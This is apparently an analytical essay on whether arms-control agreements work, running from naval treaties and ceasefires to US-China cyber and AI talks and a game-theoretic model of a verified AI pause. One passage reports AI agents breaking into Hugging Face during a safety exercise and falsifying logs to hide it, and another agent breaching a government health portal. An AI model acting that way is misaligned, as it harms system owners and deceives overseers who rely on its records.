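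Downs and his co-authors also look at breaches, which should be less distorted by states' choice of which agreements to sign. Under the Washington naval treaty, a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent, and two American carriers were closer to 36,000 tons than to the permitted 33,000. Vague wording or lack of money can't explain most of this. Their example of the battleship *Yamato* is weaker, because Japan began building it after the treaty had ended.

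Shallow agreements can still be valuable, though the objection is strong. Depth depends on what a state would have done without the agreement, which depends on what it expected its rival to do. Two governments might both plan to stop building missiles, then change their minds as soon as either suspects the other of continuing. A freeze that requires neither to change its plans could prevent this race, even though it would seem to have had no effect when compared with existing trends.

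### Which laws of war enemies keep

Studying the laws of war reduces the selection problem. Governments usually ratify these laws in peacetime, before they know whom they will fight or what they could gain by breaking a particular rule, so they can't choose only the rules that will suit them in the next war. They can still avoid rules they dislike.

The most detailed statistical study is *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) by the political scientist James Morrow, who later expanded it into a book, *Order within Anarchy* (2014). According to a review by the legal scholar Adam Chilton, the data cover all wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion, which the review dates to 1899, to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow splits each war into pairs of enemies, such as the United States and Japan in the Second World War. He rates how well each side complied with the laws of war on nine issues,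 including the treatment of prisoners and the protection of civilians.

Enemies are more likely to show restraint when both have ratified the relevant treaty, and each side's conduct then follows the other's more closely. Democracies are also more likely to comply with a treaty if they have ratified it. For other governments, ratification alone makes no difference.

The result for democracies is vulnerable to the selection objection, because the democracies that ratified may be the ones that would have behaved well anyway. Morrow himself describes a democracy's ratification as a signal that it intends to comply, and that signal can be accurate even if ratifying doesn't change what the democracy does.

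The result on reciprocity is harder to explain this way. If treaties only sorted well-behaved governments from badly behaved ones, enemies would have no obvious reason to copy each other more closely when both had ratified. Morrow (2014) argues that joint ratification lets both sides expect restraint and know what will happen if either breaks the rules. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), he says that international law, too, must be self-enforcing. The threat of retaliation remains, and the treaty makes it clearer what each side would retaliate against.

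Two enemies might also behave alike because they are fighting the same war. A desperate campaign, for instance, could lead both to treat prisoners badly even if neither was responding to the other. But such pressures would produce Morrow's result only if joint ratification happened to be more common in wars where both sides faced them. That is possible, but less simple than his explanation.

Compliance is best on issues where government policy decides what happens, and worst where individual soldiers can most easily break the rules on their own. Poison gas is in the first group, because soldiers can hardly use it without orders and special supplies. They have far more opportunity to harm prisoners and civilians without orders. If a guard shoots a prisoner, the prisoner's government may not know whether the guard acted alone or under orders. If it retaliates, it may punish a government that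 was trying to comply, but if it holds back, it may let a deliberate violation go unpunished.

This suggests that agreements work better when a government can control everyone whose conduct they limit. The ranking may also arise because governments have more to gain from attacking civilians than from using gas, and so are more tempted to break the rule protecting civilians. Both explanations could be true, since Morrow includes strategic advantage among the causes of violations.

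Violations tend to come early in a war. Germany, for example, had largely abandoned the submarine rules within about a month of the start of the Second World War. Early violations look more like the result of military plans and training that already conflicted with the rules than of gradually losing patience with the enemy. If lost patience caused most violations, they should become more common as a war goes on.

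Morrow's method has several weaknesses. Rating compliance from histories requires judgement, particularly when each side has accused the other of atrocities. Pairs of enemies in the same war are not independent cases, and a world war contributes many of them. Beth Simmons also points out that comparing governments that ratified a treaty with those that did not can understate the treaty's effects, because governments outside it may adopt its standards. In such a comparison, American restraint over gas in the Second World War would count as evidence that the Geneva Protocol did little, because the United States had not yet ratified it.

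Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco concluded in 2006 that treaties had little effect on the killing of civilians in wars between states. Their conclusion is compatible with Morrow's results, since he would expect civilians to be among the people the law protects least.

An experiment can avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides who receives which information. In *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, Chilton used a survey experiment to test whether public opinion pressures governments to obey the laws of war. He found qualified support for the idea that democracies comply when they expect the other side to do the same. Survey respondents have much less at stake than a government fighting a war, so this is better evidence about voters than about military decisions.

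### Whether ceasefire terms make peace last

*Scraps of Paper?* (Fortna 2007) compares ceasefires that failed with ones that lasted to ask whether their terms help keep the peace or only reflect how likely the enemies were to fight again. For example, fighting between Israel and its Arab neighbours resumed in October 1948, less than three months after a ceasefire, but the next ceasefire lasted for years. North and South Korea have avoided another full-scale war since 1953 without settling their dispute.

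*Scraps of Paper?* (2003) examines about fifty ceasefires after international wars that ended between 1946 and 1997. It uses hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that a peace that has lasted so far will break down in the next period. After adjusting for how decisive the victory was, how deadly the war was, how strong the two sides were and other factors, it found that peace lasted longer under stronger agreements. The terms that made a difference included demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, explicit guarantees from a third party and joint commissions for disputes.

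Fortna expects such terms to work in three ways:

- They can change incentives. Troops who have to cross an empty strip before they reach the enemy lose some of the advantage of surprise.
- They can reduce uncertainty about what the other side intends. Peacekeepers, for example, may be able to report whether an army is preparing an attack.
- They can prevent accidents from leading to war. A joint commission gives officers somewhere to take a complaint about a shooting, as the yearly naval reviews did for collisions at sea.

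In *Peace Time* (2004), Fortna finds that states usually put more effort into an agreement when peace is harder to keep, whereas the selection objection implies that strong agreements appear mostly where peace was easy anyway. Her cases therefore resemble the second row of the table, and a simple comparison would make strong agreements look less effective than they are. Of these studies, hers best answers the selection objection, provided that her measures of difficulty are good enough. She can't directly adjust for everything the two governments knew, such as a leader's private decision to attack again.

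Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008), in *Ensuring Peace*, expanded Fortna's data to cover 1914 to 2001 and found, contrary to the earlier result, that the strength of a ceasefire agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted. Peace lasted longer when the victor had replaced the loser's government. This effect faded with time if the new government was a puppet, but not if the victor imposed a democracy.

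Replacing the loser's government is nearly the opposite of limiting conduct, because it removes leaders who may still want what they fought for. A ceasefire leaves both governments and their goals in place. The finding supports the view that wars come mainly from political disputes, but it offers rivals little alternative, since two governments that want to avoid a war can't agree to let one overthrow the other.

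Chiba (2015), in *Do Stronger Cease-fire Agreements Keep Peace Longer after War?*, studied the same years as Lo and his co-authors and found that stronger agreements did stabilise peace. One of his two changes to the method was to estimate the strength of the agreement and the length of the peace together, allowing causes missing from the data to affect both. He could therefore account for the possibility that enemies who were likely to fight again also wrote stronger agreements.

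Second, he allowed the effect to change over time. Just after a war, both sides have a similar idea of who would win the next one, so even a weak agreement may hold. Later, one side may acquire new weapons or allies, and the two may no longer agree about their chances, so the terms of the agreement matter more. An average over the whole period could hide this change, because it combines years when a strong agreement was hardly needed with years when it was.

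Chiba's result suggests that the earlier disagreement came at least partly from method, since extending the data back to 1914 did not by itself make the effect disappear. But his correction depends on assumptions about causes that nobody can observe. Wars between states are also rare, so a few unusual cases can change an estimate a lot.

*Mediation Resources Peace Agreements* (2024), a review of quantitative research on civil wars, starts from Barbara Walter's argument that commitment problems make peace agreements in these wars prone to collapse. It describes four remedies that researchers have explored: outside enforcement, power-sharing, measures that make cheating on a ceasefire less worthwhile or easier to detect, and broad reforms that serve as insurance. Power-sharing and broad reforms do more than limit conduct, because they change who governs or what the sides are fighting over.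 So the survival of a comprehensive peace agreement doesn't show that its military limits would have lasted alone.

### Treaties across many fields

For a 2022 review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Steven Hoffman and colleagues collected 224 studies of treaties' effects and statistically combined the results of the 82 they considered good enough. The treaties covered trade and finance, human rights, the environment, the laws of war, maritime policy and security.

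The review found that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. In the other fields, an enforcement mechanism was the only design feature that seemed capable of making treaties more effective. The treaties that worked did so mainly through socialisation and changing norms, rather than through longer-term legal processes.

The result on enforcement matches what Downs and his co-authors found with much less data. However, rivals may be able to retaliate against violations even when a treaty's text provides no enforcement. The Geneva Protocol had no formal enforcement, but its members could retaliate with their own gas. A review that compares treaty texts may therefore miss the kind of enforcement that matters most between armed rivals.

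The average also combines very different relationships. When a government breaks a human rights treaty, the victims are usually its own citizens, and other governments have no obvious way to respond in kind. Trade partners, by contrast, can raise tariffs against each other, and enemies can resume building missiles. The poor average for human rights treaties is therefore weak evidence against limits between rivals who can both retaliate.

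Combining hundreds of studies doesn't remove a selection bias that they share. Governments may add enforcement to the treaties they already intend to keep, which makes its benefits look too large. Or they may add it to the treaties they most expect others to break, which makes its benefits look too small.

In a 2016 article on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu dealt with selection more directly by estimating governments' preferences about joining treaties and accounting for them. They still found that the treaty reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. But most of its members promise not to acquire weapons they have never had, so the result applies only partly to two established rivals who are both asked to stop something they already do.

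### What this means for rivals with opposed goals

Morrow's sample is the closest match to rivals with opposed goals, because its governments are fighting each other. It gives some reason to expect that such rivals can restrain each other if both accept the same rule and each can respond when the other breaks it. A public commitment by only one side is much less promising, particularly if that side is not a democracy. The evidence also suggests that limits work better on conduct that governments control themselves than on conduct where thousands of soldiers or officials could break the rule without permission.

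Fortna's findings suggest that bitter rivals should put more work into an agreement, even though it may still fail. Terms that separate forces and let the sides discuss accidents can help without requiring either side to give up a claim. According to Chiba's work, strong terms may start to help only years later, when the balance of power has changed, so calm early years are no reason to let them lapse.

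These studies don't establish how opposed two sides' goals can be before an agreement between them fails. Every pair in Morrow's sample was at war, but the sides in a border war want very different things from the sides in a war of conquest. Measures such as the cost of the war or the decisiveness of victory are only indirect signs of whether two governments still want incompatible things. Agreements might work well when goals are moderately opposed and fail when they are extremely opposed, and a single average would not show the difference.

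A better test would record what each government demanded before and after an agreement. Researchers could then distinguish rivals who kept a limit while their goals stayed opposed from rivals who had started to reconcile. They would also need to include limits that governments considered and rejected because, as Coe and Vaynman argue, the need for intrusive inspections may prevent many agreements from being signed.

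The studies of war and ceasefires also measure different kinds of success. Morrow examines how enemies behave once a war has started, so his results can't show that restraint made war less likely. Fortna and Chiba examine whether peace lasts, but their samples contain only states that have already fought. None of these studies covers two rivals who have never fought each other and are competing for a lead that might be permanent.

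## The United States and China: cyber theft in 2015, AI since 2024

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The promise covered trade secrets and other confidential business information, but only if the thief acted "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Whether the agreement forbade a break-in at a company therefore depended on what the government behind it meant to do with the files.

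The United States did not want to restrict espionage for state purposes. Its agencies spy on foreign governments and sometimes on foreign companies, but it says they don't pass what they learn to American firms. Earlier that year, hackers whom American officials linked to China had copied records on about 22 million people from the US government's personnel office. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, treated this as ordinary spying and said one almost had to salute the Chinese for it.

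By its own account, the United States gave up nothing it was doing, but it did hold back sanctions. In April 2015 Obama had signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the assets of foreigners who profited from hacked trade secrets. In late August, a few weeks before Xi's state visit, the *Washington Post* reported that officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. Xi sent his senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for several days of talks, and the promise followed. The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime cases, hold ministerial meetings twice a year and set up a hotline for cases that stalled.

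### Did hacking fall because of the promise?

A company can sometimes find intruders in its own network, so nobody needed inspectors in China to see whether the hacking had stopped. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported on 72 groups that it believed worked from China or in China's interest. It had counted 262 break-ins since early 2013, and the monthly number had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years.

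But the fall began around the middle of 2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye thought the causes included Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, publicity about Chinese hacking, and American pressure. Xi's campaign against corruption may also have made it riskier for officers to steal secrets for private clients.

The decline in hacking began before the agreement, which makes the agreement less likely to have been the main cause. The threat of punishment could still explain it, since the timing fits well with May 2014, when American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with hacking American companies. China may already have been cutting back when it made the promise, and the promise may have made it more embarrassing to reverse course.

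The figures could also exaggerate the fall. A security company sees only some networks, and a hacker who becomes more careful disappears from its count. At about this time, much of the hacking was moving from the armed forces to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers and contractors were generally harder to catch. Another security company, CrowdStrike, said it had stopped intrusions at seven technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the announcement, the first on the day after it.

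American officials later accused China of breaking the promise. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement, though the number of attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015. A month later, American prosecutors charged two men with hacking companies that run other firms' computer systems, and linked the men to China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations.

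The wording made such disputes hard to settle. In 2017 American prosecutors charged three employees of a security firm in Guangzhou with stealing from companies that included Trimble, a maker of satellite navigation equipment. They did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering the theft. Even if every charge was true, the case did not prove that a government had *knowingly supported* the theft. Victims could detect a break-in, but whether it broke the agreement also depended on who had ordered it and why.

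The threat behind the promise had also weakened by then. In 2018 the United States put tariffs on Chinese goods, partly over technology theft, so China was already facing some of the penalties that good behaviour was supposed to prevent. Meanwhile, the two countries kept competing in areas the promise didn't cover. In 2023 and 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had broken into power and water systems in one campaign and telephone networks in another. As the agencies described them, neither campaign was meant to help Chinese companies, so neither broke the 2015 promise, although both look more dangerous than the theft of blueprints.

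The Los Angeles Times reports that Washington now believes its cyber agreement with Beijing put American companies at a disadvantage. That judgment seems too harsh if the alternative was continued theft at the 2013 level, but more reasonable if it was the sanctions that Obama never imposed.

### What the two governments have agreed on AI

Since 2024 the two governments have taken four main steps on AI, and only two of them limit anyone's conduct.

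| | Result | Form | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | One round of talks | Separate summaries | Nothing |
| Lima, November 2024 | Shared position on nuclear weapons | Each side's written summary | Leaving the decision to use them to a machine |
| Washington, September 2026 | Regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | White House fact sheet and Chinese statements | Nothing |
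| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Understanding on military AI | Bessent's spoken account | Starting a major operation with no human involved |

Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to the Geneva talks when they met in California in November 2023. Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. The delegation soon turned to American export controls, which keep the most advanced computer chips from China. Each side therefore wanted to discuss what the other was doing and had little to offer in return.

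Six months later in Lima, Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement leaves both sides free to use AI to spot incoming missiles, choose targets or advise a president who has ten minutes to decide. It is much narrower than a commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how newspapers often describe it.

Neither side could detect a breach, because it would be software inside the other's most secret command posts. The statement probably doesn't need much checking, since few leaders want to hand the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine, and the United States had already adopted the same policy on its own in 2022. A government that feared losing its leaders and communications in a first strike would be most tempted to automate the decision, because an automatic system could still retaliate. China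 has far fewer warheads than the United States, so it may have given up slightly more. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, valued the statement mainly because it showed that the two governments could agree on anything about AI.

### The incident channel

The talks then lapsed. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without one. The Los Angeles Times reports that both governments changed their minds because they were alarmed by Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems.

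US and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations, although Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, had expected the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House then announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with another meeting due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI.

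The Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman answered questions about a "China-US AI Dialogue" without using Trump's term. In Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), he says the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, but China is willing to keep talking to Washington.

Nobody has said publicly which incidents would call for a message. Experts gave VOA, the American state broadcaster, different examples. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution described serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested a lower bar, an AI agent that gets into websites or other systems without permission. This has already happened. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging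 Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

A warning through the channel helps only if the other side believes it. Suppose that of every ten times a government finds foreign AI agents in its power grid, four are deliberate attacks and six are accidents. The government strikes back whenever it puts the chance of a deliberate attack above 30 per cent. Without the channel, it puts that chance at 40 per cent every time, so it always strikes back.

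Now suppose the other government gives early warning of five of the six accidents but only one of the four attacks, because a warning usually spoils an attack. After a warning, the chance that the incident is an attack is one in six, and the victim does not retaliate. Without a warning, the chance is three in four. The channel prevents five mistaken retaliations but leaves one real attack unanswered. It also makes the sixth accident look more like an attack than it would if there were no channel, because no warning came.

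The same message is much less convincing after the victim has complained, since an attacker would also claim that it was an accident. A government can warn early only if it learns of the incident early, and at present it may not. OpenAI says it worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. That was a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. Triolo therefore thinks that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on a threshold.

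The channel forbids nothing, so a side can fail only by not reporting an incident, and the other side would notice only if it discovered the incident itself. Each side gives up some secrecy, because a useful warning may reveal what a model can do and how its safeguards failed. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect such information, which is a mild form of the problem that Coe and Vaynman found with inspections. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, from logogram, proposes limiting the messages to technical facts about shared dangers, such as malfunctions and stolen models, and leaving attacks by either state to other channels. This would make messages easier to send, but a government in the middle of an incident may not know which kind it is dealing with.

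### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, described his plans for the dialogue in New York on 10 November. According to the summary of the Treasury's text in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he expected exchanges of good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, as well as the direct channel for incidents. None of these measures would stop either country from building or using anything. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

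Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on something more like a conduct limit. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions from the interview: "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

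A general who ordered an attack using drones that choose their own targets would break the first version but comply with the second. The second would barely constrain either country's armed forces, since neither is likely to start a war without a person deciding to. The first would constrain both much more, because each is building weapons that can act faster than people can. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require a person to approve each shot. In 2022, China proposed to the United Nations that only a narrowly defined group of fully autonomous weapons should count as unacceptable.

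No agreed text exists to decide between them, and VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the understanding. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control at all times. He may have meant the same thing as Bessent, but this account doesn't connect the remark with military decisions. That week, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed a declaration that repeats Reagan and Gorbachev's sentence about nuclear war, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The United States and China could also have put the military AI understanding in writing if both had wanted to.

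Nine days later, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. It is hard to see how either could catch the other breaking it. From outside, an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds looks the same as one who thinks about it for an hour, and a drone that waits for permission looks the same as one that doesn't.

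Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, worries more about officers deferring to AI than about drones. He told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than an enemy can. He thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommends unless the rules define which decisions people must make. If that happened, a human would be involved in every decision but have little influence on most of them.

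On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would also "do some joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no information about what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. The announcement was still a change for Trump, who had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

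Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, but by late November neither government appears to have announced that the dialogue had held its promised November round. Neither appears to have published a threshold for the incident channel. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### A first step, empty words or a trap

Supporters of the channel mostly make modest claims for it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's results may be close to the most the relationship allows, but that talking could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* advises against bargaining at this stage. It recommends that technical experts meet often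 to share information and research, and that the two sides leave red lines until they have rebuilt a minimum of trust.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, use the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement as their model. Under that agreement, American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The maritime talks have continued. *China, US hold annual maritime military safety talks in Shanghai* (Arab News, 2026) reports a three-day session in the same week as the Shenzhen summit.

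The same history also gives reasons to expect little from talks. China suspended a working group on hacking in 2014, as soon as the United States charged the five officers. It cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the defence ministers. Beijing has tended to treat talks as a favour to withdraw when relations are bad, which is when an incident channel would matter most. The Soviet and American navies protected their yearly reviews of incidents at sea by leaving them to officers and keeping them out of politics. The AI dialogue has instead started under a treasury secretary who is also negotiating over soybeans and tariffs.

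None of these statements is binding. That matters less for a notification channel than for a rule about weapons, because a channel depends more on both sides expecting it to be useful than on a penalty. The Shenzhen understanding has the weaknesses of both the 2015 promise and the Basic Principles of 1972. Nobody can observe the conduct that would break it, and the two sides may not mean the same thing by it.

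Sullivan says that Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative to restrict a capability "as being a trap". They have some reason to be suspicious. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule that restricts China's remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Bessent said in the same CNBC interview that American developers had to keep their lead. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, concludes that the United States wants to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage.

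Some Americans suspect a trap as well. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China is as uninterested in the most advanced AI as it claims. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by saying it is behind. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, thinks China's aim in this year's summits was simply "to keep dragging things out and keep talking".

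These suspicions apply more to limits on chips or AI development than to anything the two governments have agreed so far. Warning the other side about an escaped AI agent doesn't slow China down, and leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans doesn't threaten the United States' lead. Beijing probably doesn't see a trap in every limit, since it accepted the 2024 nuclear statement, which required it to give up very little. It has kept objecting to the chip controls, which hold it back a great deal.

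## Whether a verified pause in AI development would hold between two states

A pause would stop both the United States and China from training more capable AI models, which no agreement between them has done so far. Each government could still want the lead in AI, but for some years neither would do the work needed to gain it. Cheating could bring a far greater advantage than building a few extra cruisers did in the 1920s, because a country that secretly got far enough ahead might stay ahead permanently.

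### What Plan A asks of the two governments

The most detailed proposal is Plan A, from *AI 2040* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, which is led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. Plan A is written as a year-by-year story, which the group offers as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the story, the deal delays superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every kind of thinking, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's aim of a "verified slowdown", and Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as, at the most basic level, an arms control deal.

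Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains that the plan works by controlling compute, the chips and electricity that AI runs on. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for data centres, many of which use as much power as a small city. The planners expect to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. All these chips go into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can inspect what the other is doing.

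In Gan's summary of the plan, in a paper on how long such a deal could last, the governments make the deal in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Before the pause, they raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate. During the pause, they use the AI they already have to work out how to make stronger AI safe.

Developers also have to publish their research, although their customers' conversations stay private. And each side must be able to destroy the data centres that the other builds after the deal begins. Kokotajlo explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that compute keeps growing while the deal lasts, so if the deal collapsed, the race would resume much faster than before. Destroying the new data centres would return both sides to roughly where they started. The United States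 might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without killing anyone or starting a world war.

Plan A would do more than limit conduct, because it would probably also let China catch up. Plan A counts this as a reason for China to sign, since China is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. For the United States, giving up its lead would be a major concession. Britain gave up its naval lead in 1922, but it expected to lose that lead anyway.

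Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimate a 5 to 20 per cent chance that something like Plan A happens. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

### Gan's four payoffs

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan studies whether two rivals would keep an agreement to a verified pause in AI development. Gan imagines a leader and a follower who can each pause or secretly continue development.

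| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan calculates these numbers from simpler ones. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth 4, which the two split evenly unless one breaks out alone and takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 if both advance. If one advances alone and breaks out, it gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, and the country that paused gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

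Gan chose these values to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them. He says no evidence guides the values of survival and control.

The payoffs are ordered as in a Prisoners' Dilemma. In a repeated game, the value of later rounds could keep both sides from cheating, but Gan's game has only one round. A state that cheats still risks being caught before it wins. If the other state finds out in time, it restarts its own programme, and both get 1.0, the same payoff as in a race.

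If q is the chance of catching a breakout in time, cheating has an expected value of 3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q, and complying has a value of 2.5. Cheating stops being the better choice once q reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

At that threshold, a breakout would still succeed about 68 per cent of the time. It isn't worth trying because success gains only 0.7 over cooperation, while failure loses 1.5. These payoffs may deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but they would give the other government little reassurance if its rival miscalculated.

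### What monitoring has to achieve and what it may cost

The time available to respond matters as much as the quality of the inspections. Gan measures monitoring by m, the monthly rate at which it would expose an ongoing breakout. If the response window is w months, the chance of catching a breakout in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A 32 per cent chance requires mw to be at least 0.383, so halving the window doubles the monitoring rate that the two sides need.

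Monitoring also costs each country 27m in the example. A country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will accept at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. A deal can work only if

0.383/w ≤ m ≤ 0.056.

Some monitoring rate m satisfies both conditions as long as the window is at least 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the burden of enough monitoring to deter cheating would exceed the value of the deal. At the start of the pause the follower's window is 12 months, so a rate of 0.032 findings a month is enough to deter cheating. Monitoring at that rate would take about 31 months on average to expose a breakout.

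A government that wanted to catch nine breakouts in ten would need six times as much monitoring. In Gan's units, this would cost about 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it stands to gain. The cost per unit of monitoring would have to fall by more than two-thirds before that much was worth paying for.

### Why the example fails after month 18.9

The follower starts six months behind the leader. It does its own research and also copies the leader, and the copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. Copying slows as the gap narrows because there is less left to copy, so the follower would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped.

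When both sides pause, the gap between them stays the same, but compute keeps doubling every six months. In the model, quadrupling compute doubles research speed, so after two years the follower could do its own research at four times the original speed. Copying doesn't speed up, so the catch-up time falls by about half instead of three-quarters.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time after a breakout | Findings a month needed to deter it | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
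|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The deal stops working at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

By then, neither side has broken a rule, and the leader is exactly as far ahead as when they signed. Governments that judged their safety by the visible gap would not notice the problem. An inspection standard can go out of date in the same way. A promise to detect a breakout within a year might look reasonable at the start, but if the follower broke out at month 12 and inspectors took ten months to notice, the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

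### What moves the date

Gan varies the example to see which assumptions matter.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never can |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
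| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It never can |

The pause in the example is scheduled to last 36 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause holds until too little time remains for a breakout to succeed before the restart.

A two-month delay in responding, whether from argument in a cabinet or from getting idle research teams back to work, shortens the agreement by eight months.

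More equal rivals have less time. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No deal is possible at the original cost of monitoring, though one could at least start if monitoring cost half as much. If the two sides are also equal in capability, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead at once, so a pause can hold only if a small lead isn't decisive. If a decisive lead requires the equivalent of 12 months' full-speed progress, the pause can last until month 12.4, but if six months' progress is enough, it can't begin.

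Plan A deliberately makes the rivals more equal by publishing research and letting other countries catch up. These measures may make AI safer and the deal fairer, but in Gan's model they also shorten the time either side has to respond.

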